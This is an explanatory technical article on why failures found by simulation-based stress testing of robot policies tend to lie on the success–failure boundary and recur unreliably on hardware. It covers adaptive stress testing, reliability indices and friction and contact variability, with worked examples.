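# Why robot failures found by optimizers often sit on brittle decision boundaries

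## What does it mean for a robot failure to sit on a decision boundary?

Simulation-based failure search tests a robot by using an optimization algorithm to find simulated situations where it fails. Engineers use it because hardware trials are slow and can break things, and because a good robot fails so seldom that random trials may turn up nothing. Simulated trials are much faster. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran 30,000 pick-and-place attempts in under 14 hours on a single workstation. How useful the resulting failures are depends on whether they would also happen outside the exact conditions of the simulation. One suspicion is that many would not, because the optimizer tends to stop just past the boundary between success and failure, where a few millimetres of displacement or a slightly rougher surface would have made the attempt succeed.

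The policy is the controller under test, now usually a neural network. It takes in an observation, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs an action. The action changes the scene, and the policy observes and acts again until the attempt ends. A scenario is one full setting of the test conditions. For a two-fingered gripper that has to lift a box from a table and hold it, the scenario fixes the box's pose (its position and orientation), mass and friction, and whether and when anything bumps it. A scenario search varies some of these conditions, here pose, mass and friction. It simulates the attempt, computes a number called the objective from the result, and uses it to choose what to try next.

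*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates falsification, which looks for any failing scenario, from most-likely-failure analysis, which looks for the failing scenario with the highest probability under an assumed distribution of conditions. Both produce individual scenarios that an engineer can set up on a bench and replay. The survey also covers estimating the overall failure probability, which produces a single number.

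### Failure region, failure boundary and margin

Suppose for now that a scenario always gives the same outcome. The failure region is then the set of scenarios in which the policy fails, and the failure boundary is the surface that separates it from the rest. In a simple static model of the gripper, two fingers each press on a box with 10 newtons, so friction can support at most 20 newtons times the friction coefficient. A 0.5 kg box weighs about 4.9 newtons, so it stays up when the coefficient is at least 0.245 and slips when it is lower. On a chart of mass against friction, the failure boundary is a straight line through the origin. A 0.5 kg box with a coefficient of 0.20 lies in the failure region, with a coefficient 0.045 below the boundary value for its mass.

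Kim fitted a boundary of this kind to simulated trials of a scripted controller. On the fitted curve, a 0.5 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56, and a 1 kg object needs about 0.82. The real boundary is less sharp than the curve implies. Given one failed and one successful trial chosen at random, the underlying model assigns the higher risk to the failed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

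Margin is the distance from a failing scenario to the nearest point of the failure boundary. Pose is measured in millimetres and mass in kilograms, so calculating this distance requires a common scale. Structural engineers use standard deviations as that scale when they calculate how close a beam or bridge is to collapse. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) describes the classic version, the Hasofer-Lind index, which is the shortest distance from typical conditions to the failure surface. The point where that shortest line meets the surface is the most probable failure point. Margin can be measured on the same kind of scale, but it starts from a failing scenario instead of typical conditions.

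Many current policies do not give the same outcome every time. Diffusion and flow-matching policies are neural networks that build each action by refining a sample of random noise, and they normally draw fresh noise for every action. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) point out that nearby noise samples can lead to substantially different actions. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows a single task scenario in which some noise samples led to success and others to failure, so one failed run may just be the result of an unlucky noise sample.

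For such systems, Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2025), in *AL-SPCE*, define a conditional failure probability, which is how often the system fails in a fixed scenario as the simulator's hidden randomness varies. They also note that fixing the random seed makes the same simulator deterministic. A search that runs every scenario once under one seed will therefore show a sharp boundary that holds only for that seed, and a scenario that fails one time in twenty can look like one that always fails. When outcomes are random, the failure region has to be defined as the scenarios that fail more often than a stated rate. Kim defines the failure boundary as the surface where the expected success rate is 50%.

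Outcomes also vary between runs on real hardware. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) had a low-cost arm pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, and ran some of the trained networks twice on the same ten placements. Of 120 placements, 40 changed outcome between the two runs. Excluding pairs of runs with no successes, 23 of 44 failures became successes on the second attempt. The operator re-placed the balls by hand each time, so these changes reflect both randomness in the policy and small errors in position. Because no optimizer picked the placements, a scenario search on that arm would have to find failures that disappear on a second try more than about half the time before anyone could blame the search.

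### Action, outcome and score

"Decision boundary" is ambiguous in robot testing because an attempt involves three different boundaries, and a small change can cross one without crossing the others.

The action-switching boundary is where the policy switches from one action to another. For example, the gripper approaches from the left if the box is slightly left of centre and from the right if it is slightly right. In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) describes how an optimal policy divides the possible states into regions, each with its own best action, so the chosen action changes only where regions meet. This theory covers policies with a regular threshold structure. A neural network that outputs continuous motions may not have such a clear boundary, but one can still look for states where its output is unusually sensitive.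 *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) disturbs the robot slightly and compares the resulting change in predicted actions with the difference between two samples at the same observation.

Crossing an action-switching boundary may be harmless, since both approaches can end with the box in the air.

The physical outcome boundary is where the physical result changes, such as from the finger touching the box to missing it, or from the box holding to slipping. The policy may issue the same commands on both sides. *CLIFT* (2026) reports an example with π0.5, a large pretrained policy that maps images and language to robot actions. On two tasks, π0.5 went through its motions whether or not the manipulation had worked, so its actions did not show whether it had crossed the boundary.

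People choose the scoring boundary when they set the numbers in a test's rule for success. Kim counts an object as placed if it comes to rest within 3 cm of the target, and stops the attempt after 15 seconds. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) requires an object to end within 2 inches of its neighbour in one task and within 1.75 inches of a line in another. The condition must hold for 5 seconds, and most tasks have a 30-second limit. In the line task, an object 1.74 inches away passes and one 1.76 inches away fails, though the two results are physically almost identical.

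How often the clock decides the matter varies a good deal. In Cowling's trials 9 of 877 failures had the ball still in the gripper when the 30 seconds ran out. Timeouts made up 38% of failures for one of the arms in Kim's simulations. That larger figure does not show that those attempts were nearly successful, because an arm that makes no progress at all also times out. (A success checker can also misread the scene, which is an error in the test and a separate matter from where the threshold lies.)

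The scenario search uses only the scored outcome, so the failure boundary is where the score changes from pass to fail. If the task depends on an abrupt event, such as dropping the box, physics determines where that boundary lies. The tester's chosen threshold determines it when the result varies smoothly, as the final distance from a target does. A failure can be marginal in either case, but lengthening a time limit fixes only failures at a boundary set by the tester's threshold.

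### How often a marginal failure recurs

The practical test of a failure found by an optimizer is to set up the scenario again and see whether the robot still fails. The reproduction rate is the share of replays in which it does. No replay on hardware matches the simulation exactly, and the difference between the scenario as simulated and as set up is called the physical deviation. *CLIFT* notes that real trials cannot start from identical states, and that small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can change the difficulty of a task considerably.

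Seen from close enough, a smooth boundary looks flat, and along a flat boundary only movement straight across it can change the outcome. Let a failing scenario have margin m. On hardware, the physical deviation moves it across the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation s. There may also be a systematic shift b, the same in every replay, because the simulator has some property of the real setup wrong. Count b as positive when hardware is harsher than the simulation and pushes the scenario deeper into failure. The scenario then really sits at m + b + sZ, where Z is a standard normal random number, and the robot fails whenever this sum is above zero. That happens when Z exceeds −(m + b)/s, and by the symmetry of the normal curve the probability is

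reproduction rate = Φ((m + b)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Margin m | Shift b | Deviation s | Reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 50% |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 98% |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 58% |

With no systematic shift, a failure exactly on the boundary recurs half the time, however carefully it is replayed. Care matters once there is some margin. A failure with a margin of 0.6 is almost certain to recur when the setup varies by 0.3, but recurs only about half the time when it varies by 3. The table also shows that a low reproduction rate does not prove a small margin. A rate of 16% can come from a failure on the boundary and a slightly forgiving robot, or from a deeper failure and a very inaccurate simulator.

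The same formula covers randomness in the policy if the failure rate rises across the boundary along a cumulative normal curve of width w. The denominator becomes √(s² + w²), which moves every rate closer to 50%, except at m + b = 0, where the rate stays at 50%.

Such shifts occur in practice. Hickok ran five policies on 45 matched layouts, in simulation and then on the physical arm, which gives 225 pairs of attempts. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, and in only 10 did the reverse happen. Random deviation alone should have produced roughly similar numbers of flips in each direction, so b was positive here. Hickok traces much of the gap on one group of tasks to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in simulation, so the arm displaced it more easily. Of the 99 simulated failures, 89 recurred on hardware. The layouts came from a benchmark rather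 than a scenario search, so this 90% rate is not an estimate for optimizer-found failures, but it does show how simulated failures can look robust, whatever their margins, when the task is harder on the real robot.

### A small pocket is different from an edge

The formula assumes that the boundary is flat. Structural engineers make the same simplification in the first-order reliability method. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) describes this method as replacing the failure region with everything beyond a plane that touches it at the nearest failing point. The approximation can be inaccurate when the region has a complicated shape, as *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) also notes.

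Suppose the policy fails only inside a ball of radius 1, in some space of scenario parameters, and succeeds everywhere around it. The scenario at the centre has a margin of 1, the largest possible in this region. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every parameter, the total displacement grows as 0.2 times the square root of the number of parameters.

With 4 parameters, the typical displacement is about 0.4, and the scenario leaves the ball about 5 times in 100,000. With Kim's 8 parameters, all treated as continuous, it would leave less than once in 600 tries. At 25 parameters, the typical displacement equals the radius, and the failure recurs about half the time. At 100 parameters, the displacement is about 2, twice the radius, and the failure practically never recurs. If the boundary were flat, with the same margin of 1 and the same noise, movement in the 99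 directions parallel to it would not matter, and the failure would recur in all but about 3 replays in 10 million.

A search over mass, friction and pose has only a handful of parameters, but Corso and colleagues stress that disturbances often unfold over time. A sideways push on the box that can change 20 times a second for 5 seconds already takes 100 numbers to specify. A failure that depends on such a sequence can be very brittle and yet lie at the centre of its own region, far from the edge of any large one. Evidence that a failure is brittle is therefore not automatically evidence that it has a small margin.

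### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that scenario searches tend to return failures whose margin is small compared with the physical deviation, so a slight change in pose, friction or timing turns many of them back into successes. Because the claim is about which failures the search selects, it is most likely to hold for searches that favour likely failures, such as adaptive stress testing, or that look for the smallest disturbance that breaks the policy.

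The claim that optimizers find failures near decision boundaries could be false because failure regions are broad. In Kim's uniform sample for one arm, 6,668 of 10,000 simulated attempts failed, and if those failures fill a large region, an optimizer has little reason to end up near its edge. The count alone doesn't show that they do, since a policy that fails two times in three everywhere would give the same total. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, argued that a search for single failures would more likely return cases far from the boundary. They therefore built a tool that looks for the boundary deliberately, by evolving pairs of similar inputs of which one passes and the other fails. They didn't measure where ordinary searches end up, but if those searches already stopped at the boundary, there would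 be much less need for the tool.

The claim could also fail because of the objective. Many searches minimize a quantity called robustness, which is positive when the robot meets its specification and negative when it violates it. Corso and colleagues explain that the size of a negative value shows how much the robot has violated the specification. For the box, the objective might be the highest point at which the gripper still holds it, minus the required height. An optimizer that keeps lowering this value after the first failure moves from failures where the box slips in the last centimetre to failures where it never leaves the table.

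## Why does a search for the likeliest or smallest failure stop at the boundary?

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure under an assumed probability model of disturbances. It scores every failure the same, so making a failure worse doesn't improve the score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an airborne system that detects possible collisions and tells the pilot to climb or descend. For a robot, the disturbances could include pushes, sensor noise and the movements of a person nearby.

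### How adaptive stress testing scores a run

The method treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each time step, the search algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a sideways push on the box. The policy under test reacts, the simulator advances, and the algorithm receives a reward. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning to search for the sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward. The tester has to supply a model p(x | s), the probability density of disturbance x in simulation state s. A sensible model makes light pushes much more likely than hard ones.

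Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the reward by cases. Leaving out an optional training aid, and with log-probability as the step reward, it is:

- log p(x | s) for each step before the run ends;
- 0 if the run ends in a failure;
- −A − B·d if the run reaches its time limit without a failure, where A is a large penalty, d is the miss distance and B sets its weight.

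The miss distance is any measure of how close the run came to failing. Lee and colleagues use the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Their reward has the same structure, except that a failure earns a fixed bonus instead of 0.

The total reward of a failing run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its disturbances, which equals the log-probability of the whole sequence. Ranking failing runs by total reward therefore ranks them by likelihood. A run that doesn't fail is scored the same way, but with the penalty A subtracted. The best failing run scores higher than every non-failing run as long as A is larger than the difference in log-probability between the likeliest non-failing run and that failing run. Testers make A far larger than that. Koren and colleagues use a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 times a normalized distance to failure, when they test a neural network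 that balances a pole on a moving cart.

The miss distance matters a great deal before the search finds a failure, because it shows which unsuccessful runs came close, but it has no effect on how two failures compare. Lee and colleagues say that they do not distinguish degrees of failure, and that once the search has found one, all further effort goes into making the path more likely. They count it as a failure when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Planes that pass 99 feet apart therefore get the same final reward as planes that collide, and the near miss scores higher overall if the flying that leads to it is slightly more likely.

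### Why the best-scoring failure has no margin

Suppose the test conditions are n independent standard normal numbers, z = (z₁, …, zₙ), with typical conditions at the origin. The log of their joint density is a constant minus ½‖z‖², where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin, so the likeliest failing scenario is the one nearest the origin.

Now let the policy fail whenever a·z ≥ β, where a is a vector of length 1 and β is positive. The failure boundary is a flat surface at distance β from the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a·z is never larger than ‖z‖, so every failing scenario satisfies

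β ≤ a·z ≤ ‖z‖.

The failure closest to the mean is z = βa, at distance β. At that point a·z equals β, so the scenario lies on the boundary and its margin is zero.

The likeliest failure, z*, lies on the boundary of a failure region of any shape, provided that the region includes its own boundary and does not contain the mean. Suppose instead that all scenarios near z* also failed. Moving z* slightly towards the mean, to (1 − ε)z*, would then give another failure with a higher density, so z* would not be the likeliest.

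Disturbances that unfold over time fit the same pattern. Let a box receive 100 sideways pushes in one attempt, each an independent standard normal number, and let it slip if they add up to 30 or more by the end. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, so β is 3. The likeliest failure is a steady push of 0.3 at every step, which adds up to exactly 30. Its log-probability is lower than that of no push at all by ½ × 100 × 0.3², or 4.5. A steady push of 0.33 would add up to 33 and have a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, but it costs 5.4 and earns nothing extra. (One enormous push of 30 would also reach the boundary, at a cost of 450.)

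### Design points and dominating points

Structural engineers call the failing point nearest the mean the most probable failure point, or design point, and its distance β from the mean is the Hasofer–Lind index. Hasofer and Lind presented their approach in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974), where "invariant" means that the result does not depend on how one writes the failure condition. For the gripper, one could subtract the weight of the box from the available friction force and check whether the result is negative, or divide the force by the weight and check whether the ratio is below 1. These formulas give different numbers for the same box, but they change from pass to fail at the same place, so they have the same nearest failing point.

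*Solution for Second Moment Reliability Index* (1978) uses the geometry of the failure surface and a sphere centred on the origin to find the distance from the origin to the surface. The sphere can be pictured as growing until it first touches the surface. Engineers usually look for the design point only on this surface, where the margin is zero by definition. Adaptive stress testing searches the whole failure region but reaches the same point if the mean is safe and the search finds the true optimum.

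The design point also appears in large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the chance of an extreme event shrinks as the event becomes more extreme. The theory assigns each point a rate, which is higher for less likely points. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) gives the rate for standard normal conditions as ½‖z‖², so the failing point with the lowest rate is again the one nearest the mean. Raising e to minus that point's rate gives a rough estimate of the failure probability. For β = 3 the estimate is 0.011, about eight times the true value of 0.00135. The paper's more refined formula also uses the curvature of the boundary, and for a flat boundary it gives 0.00148, less than 10% too high.

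If the failure region has several parts, one point may not be enough to describe it. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of dominating points, all on the edge of the rare-event set. At each dominating point, a flat surface tangent to the surface of equal rate cuts off the space beyond it. Together these spaces must cover every failure, and every point must be needed to do so. The most significant points have the lowest rate of any failure. Statisticians use dominating points for importance sampling, which means simulating more often near the likeliest failures and then correcting the estimate for the extra sampling.

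There can be very many dominating points. Bai and colleagues added random noise to a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit and studied when a small neural network would misread it. Their algorithm took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and they stopped it before it had found them all.

Honnappa, Pasupathy and Jaiswal (2018), in *Dominating Points of Gaussian Extremes*, show that when conditions are normally distributed, a convex failure region that excludes the mean has a single dominating point, which need not be the closest failing point in ordinary distance. Suppose a conveyor places boxes with a standard deviation of 1 mm across the belt and 5 mm along it, and the gripper misses when the two offsets add up to 15 mm or more. The closest failure is 7.5 mm in each direction. The dominating point, which is the likeliest failure, is about 0.6 mm across and 14.4 mm along, because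 large errors are much more common along the belt than across it. Both points lie on the failure boundary.

### When the likeliest failure lies deeper

The proof doesn't apply if the policy fails in the mean scenario. That scenario is then the likeliest failure, and it may lie far inside the failure region. This might well happen with a policy as weak as the one on Kim's arm that failed two attempts in three. Searches for likely failures are mainly useful for policies that usually succeed, and those policies will often succeed in the mean scenario.

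The density also has to fall all the way from the mean into the failure region. Suppose a gripper mostly handles cardboard boxes, with friction coefficients around 0.50, but one box in ten is smooth plastic, with coefficients around 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.02. In the simple static model, a 0.5 kg box slips if its coefficient is below 0.245. The most likely failure is now an ordinary plastic box at 0.15. Moving towards the boundary at 0.245 would make the failure less likely, so a search for the most likely failure doesn't end there. When Honnappa and colleagues extend their result to mixtures of normal distributions, they exclude this case by requiring that none of the component means lies in the failure region.

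A uniform distribution doesn't steer the search in any direction. If a box is equally likely to be anywhere on the table, a failing position at the edge of the failure region is as likely as one at its centre. Many tests combine uniform conditions with others whose values are not equally likely. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They drew the starting positions and speeds from uniform ranges, but penalized unlikely pedestrian motion and sensor noise. Such a search will tend towards starting conditions that need only small disturbances to cause a collision. The disturbances should end up on the boundary, but a starting position can lie anywhere in the range that allows the collision with the smallest penalty.

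If a system has several separate failure regions, the search still returns a failure with little margin, but it may not be the likeliest one. A search that settles in one region finds that region's closest point to the mean, even if another region comes much closer. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses how this affects probability estimates. In a one-dimensional version of its example, a system fails above 3 or below −2. Importance sampling centred on 3 will usually report a failure probability near 0.00135 with a reassuringly small estimated error, but the true probability is 0.024, about 18 times higher. For someone who replays failures on hardware, the failure found at 3 is just as marginal as the one missed at −2.

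### How much of the brittleness comes from rarity

Even without an optimizer, rare failures tend to be marginal. Take a flat boundary at β = 3, so that the policy fails once in about 741 random trials. Among those failures, the distance past the boundary averages

φ(3)/Φ(−3) − 3 ≈ 0.28 standard deviations,

where φ is the standard normal density. Half of them have a margin of less than about 0.2. The reason is that the normal density falls steeply out there, and a scenario at 3.5 is only about a fifth as likely as one at 3.

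With a physical deviation of s = 0.3 and no systematic shift, the reproduction-rate formula predicts that these failures recur in about 76% of replays on average. The likeliest failure, which has zero margin, recurs in 50%. The same deviation gives the following results for other values of β.

| Distance β from mean to boundary | Failure frequency | Mean margin of random failures | Reproduction rate, random failures | Reproduction rate, likeliest failure |
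|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.53 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.37 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 0.28 | 76% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.19 | 70% | 50% |

As failures become rarer, random ones move closer to the boundary, and large-deviations theory predicts this concentration in much more general settings. The optimizer then removes the remaining margin. At β = 3, rarity accounts for the drop from 100% to 76%, and optimization for the further drop to 50%. A fair test of whether a search causes brittle failures therefore compares them with failures from random trials of the same policy, some of which would also disappear on replay.

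The result depends on how large the physical deviation is relative to the spread of conditions in the test. With s = 0.03, nearly all of the random failures would recur, while the likeliest failure would still have a 50% chance of recurring. If the deviation were as large as the assumed spread, most random failures at β = 3 would have too little margin to make them much more likely to recur than the likeliest one.

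### Small perturbations, early stopping and shortened runs

A search can end at the boundary even without a probability model. Many tests start from a scenario in which the policy succeeds and look for the smallest change that makes it fail. If the penalty grows with the size of the change, the argument about moving towards the mean applies again, with the starting scenario in place of the mean. When all the scenarios close to a failure also fail, the change can be made slightly smaller, which lowers the penalty and still produces a failure. A penalty that only counts how many conditions have changed does not drive the search towards the boundary, because making a change slightly smaller does not reduce the count.

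Koren and Kochenderfer's crosswalk test uses a measure of size as a stand-in for likelihood. It penalizes each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the expected disturbance in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. A normal log-density subtracts half the square of this distance instead. In the example with 100 pushes, a steady push of 0.3 and a single push of 30 would now get the same penalty, although the first is vastly more likely. Both add up to exactly 30, which puts them on the boundary, and any set of pushes that adds up to 33 gets a larger penalty. The stand-in therefore changes which boundary failure scores best, but it still doesn't favor deeper failures.

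Stopping early also produces marginal failures. Even when the objective is robustness, an engineer who needs only one counterexample may stop the search at the first negative value. That failure is only as far past the boundary as the last step took it.

How much this matters depends on the step size. Suppose a search moves straight outward from the mean towards the boundary at β = 3, stops at the first failure, and is equally likely to overshoot by any amount up to one full step. With s = 0.3, the failures it finds reproduce 57% of the time on average if the steps are 0.1 standard deviations, and 88% if they are a full standard deviation. Random failures reproduce 76% of the time. The search matches that rate with steps of about 0.46 standard deviations, so a search with larger steps can find failures that reproduce more often than random ones, even though it stops at the first failure.

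Adaptive stress testing keeps searching after it finds the first failure. Lee and colleagues ran most of their searches for a fixed number of iterations, using 2,000 for each two-aircraft encounter. Extra computing time therefore brings a search for likely failures closer to the boundary, but takes a search for low robustness further from it.

The simulated run, or episode, also ends when the policy fails. In the cart example of Koren and colleagues, this happens when the pole tilts past a set angle or the cart moves too far from its starting point. A pole that would have tipped one degree further and then recovered leaves the same record as one that was about to fall. The search therefore cannot rank the worse case higher, and an engineer cannot sort the saved failures by severity without running them again past the limit. Severity differs from margin, but where worse outcomes lie deeper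 in the failure region, ending the run removes the most obvious clue to which failures would still occur if conditions changed.

Comparing two versions of a policy can narrow the margin further. Lee and colleagues also describe differential adaptive stress testing, which looks for scenarios where a new system fails and a baseline does not. The reward includes a penalty if the baseline fails, and otherwise a bonus that grows with the baseline's miss distance. If both systems have flat, parallel boundaries, at 3.0 for the new one and 3.2 for the baseline, every scenario where only the new system fails lies in the strip between them. Its margin is then below 0.2, and with s = 0.3 the failure recurs less than 75% of the time, whatever the optimizer does. Two policies with very different weaknesses would allow much larger margins.

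### Why real searches may miss the likeliest failure

All of this assumes that the search finds the optimum, but real searches often don't. Koren and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing is prone to local convergence, so it can settle on a failure that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

The way the search controls the simulator can also prevent fine adjustments. The collision-avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a closed program with a hidden internal state, so their algorithm chose seeds for the random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The algorithm can repeat a promising sequence of seeds and try new ones from any point in it. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so it cannot reduce a manoeuvre by one per cent to see whether the planes still come too close. It returns the best run it drew. Parts of that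 run may be ordinary random samples, so its margin could be closer to that of a random failure than to zero.

Koren and Kochenderfer's results confirm that solvers fall short of the optimum. They ran four solvers from the same 32 starting points at the crosswalk. The likeliest collision that a tree search found had a total Mahalanobis distance of 146. Two neural-network solvers reached 139 and 126, and a fourth, trained on the whole range of starting conditions, reached 99. At least the first three had therefore missed a more likely collision at one of the points they tested. When the fourth solver could also choose starting conditions between the 32 points, it found a collision at 92.

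The paper reports likelihoods rather than margins, and a margin cannot be calculated from a likelihood. Unnecessary disturbance might push a run deeper into failure, or it might have nothing to do with the collision. The second could easily happen, because each time step had six disturbance values and a run could last 50 steps. Purely random disturbances over a full run would add up to a total distance of about 117, more than the best collisions needed. A solver could lose a lot of likelihood to irrelevant sensor noise and still return a collision that a slightly slower pedestrian would have avoided. Falling short of the optimum therefore weakens the proof, but it does not show that the failures were deep.

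The probability model can also be wrong. In the aircraft tests, the simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. Until then, they flew according to a statistical model of normal flight that did not account for the instruction. The search found several near-collisions in which a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction before complying, and Lee and colleagues note that pilots do not normally behave this way. These failures were likely under the model, or at least likelier than the alternatives the search had found, but much less likely in real flight.

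When runs can end at different times, the choice of units can change which failure scores best. Suppose the run with the 100 pushes ended as soon as the total reached 30. Each step would add a constant to the log-density, about −0.92 for a standard normal push, so longer runs would accumulate a larger penalty. The highest total reward would then come from 22 pushes of about 1.36 instead of 100 pushes of 0.3. Expressing force in a unit ten times larger would make the constant positive, and longer runs would score higher. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it has no such constant.

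Such errors in the probability model usually move the result along the failure boundary, not away from it, because the boundary depends on the policy, the simulated physics and the scoring rule, not on the probability model. If the conveyor in the earlier example had equal errors in both directions, the likeliest miss would be at 7.5 mm each way instead of 0.6 and 14.4 mm. Both points have zero margin. An incorrect model produces a deep failure only if it places a peak of probability inside the failure region or makes the density flat there. Otherwise the engineer gets a failure that is both marginal and unlikely to occur in practice.

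## Why can a small change in pose, friction or timing flip the outcome?

A failure on the boundary matters in practice only if real conditions vary enough to cross the boundary and the outcome changes quickly there. Both are often true of manipulation and walking because these tasks depend on contact. Contacts form, break and start to slide abruptly, and friction varies across a surface.

### Sticking and slipping

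Coulomb's law, the standard simple model of dry friction, limits the friction force to the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. Below that limit, friction matches the load pulling on the contact, and the surfaces stick. When the load exceeds the limit, friction can't rise further and the surfaces slide.

If two fingers each press on a 0.5 kg box with 8 newtons, friction can support up to 16 newtons times the coefficient of friction. The box weighs about 4.9 newtons, so it stays in place if the coefficient is at least 0.307. At 0.31 it does not move. At 0.30, friction falls short by about 0.1 newtons, or 2% of the weight, and the box accelerates downwards at 0.21 m/s². If it has to slide 3 cm to leave the fingers, it drops out in just over half a second.

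The distance the box slides changes smoothly with friction, but a longer hold magnifies the effect of a small shortfall. In a hold of 0.2 seconds, a coefficient 0.01 too low lets the box slip by about 6 mm. In a hold of 5 seconds, a coefficient only 0.0001 too low lets it slip by 4 cm. The gripper's motion also moves the boundary. Accelerating upwards at 1 m/s² raises the required coefficient to 0.338, so a box with a coefficient of 0.32 would stay put in a gentle lift but start to slip at this acceleration.

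Suppose friction varies between replays with a standard deviation of 0.03. By the reproduction-rate formula, a simulated drop at a friction of 0.30 recurs about 59% of the time, because its margin is only about 0.007. A drop at 0.20 has a margin of 0.107 and fails to recur only about twice in 10,000 replays.

### Clearance and timing

Pose matters most where parts have to fit past each other. A gripper that opens to 60 mm has 5 mm to spare on each side of a centred box 50 mm wide. If the box is 4.9 mm off centre, both fingers slide down beside it, but at 5.1 mm one finger lands on top and the gripper pushes the box into the table. If the position varies by 2 mm between replays, a failure found with the box 5.5 mm off centre recurs about 60% of the time, and one found at 9 mm recurs 98% of the time.

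With fingers 20 mm wide, turning the box by 15° also reduces the clearance on each side from 5 mm to about 1.4 mm, and at 20° the box no longer fits. A 2 mm offset that is harmless when the box is straight therefore causes a failure when the box is turned by 15°.

When the object moves, an error in timing becomes an error in pose. A box on a conveyor running at 200 mm per second covers the 5 mm of clearance in 25 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so a policy that acts one frame later than usual can miss a box it would otherwise have grasped.

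Timing also matters when several contacts should happen at once. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) notes that impacts planned to be simultaneous may happen at slightly different times on hardware. These timing differences, together with vibration from the impact, cause a brief response that varies unpredictably each time. A walking robot has a similar difficulty at every step, because when and at what angle a foot lands determines the state in which the next step begins.

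### How much friction and contact vary on hardware

The assumed standard deviation of 0.03 is within the range that *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (Yu, Bauza and colleagues, 2016) measured on real surfaces. An industrial arm slid a steel block over plates of four materials while a sensor recorded the friction force. In a separate experiment, the arm repeated the same 15 cm push, at 20 mm per second, 2,000 times on each material.

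| Surface | Standard deviation of friction coefficient across the plate | Change in friction over 100 passes | Standard deviation of final position | Standard deviation of final rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin (hard plastic) | 0.016 | −22.2% | 3.4 mm | 1.3° |
| ABS (hard plastic) | 0.017 | −13.6% | 5.5 mm | 3.2° |
| Plywood | 0.024 | −11.3% | 8.1 mm | 4.2° |
| Polyurethane (rubber-like) | 0.064 | −2.3% | 11.7 mm | 4.5° |

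With these standard deviations in place of 0.03, the simulated drop at 0.30 would recur 54% to 66% of the time. The drop at 0.20 would still recur at least 95% of the time. Friction between a steel block and a plate is only a rough guide to friction between fingertips and a box, but gripper pads are often rubbery, and friction varied most on the rubber-like surface.

Wear is a different kind of error because it moves every replay in the same direction. Delrin had the most uniform friction of the four materials, but its coefficient fell from about 0.16 to 0.12 with use, a drop of more than twice its standard deviation across the plate. If gripper pads wore the same way, the real robot would drop boxes the simulated one could hold.

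The spread in the repeated pushes was far larger than the measurement error, which was below 0.5 mm and 0.5°. On ABS, the final positions formed at least three clusters. If the line between success and failure ran between two of these clusters, the same push would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

Differences in the block's starting angle explain much of this apparent randomness. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, reanalysed the 2,000 pushes and found that the block did not always start at the same angle to the plate. After each push, the robot dragged it back only roughly to the middle, and friction depended on the direction of sliding. Accounting for the starting angle reduced the typical error in predicting the final rotation from 4.5° to 1.1° on polyurethane and from 4.7° to 2.1° on plywood, but the error on Delrin stayed at 1.3°.

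Ma and Rodriguez conclude that the variability in the block's motion is "explainable but inevitable in practice". Many simulators would not show it. When Ma and Rodriguez simulated 500 pushes with friction equal in all directions, the paths were identical when measured from the block's starting pose. A scenario search in such a simulator could vary the block's angle on the table without revealing that the angle affects the path on a real table.

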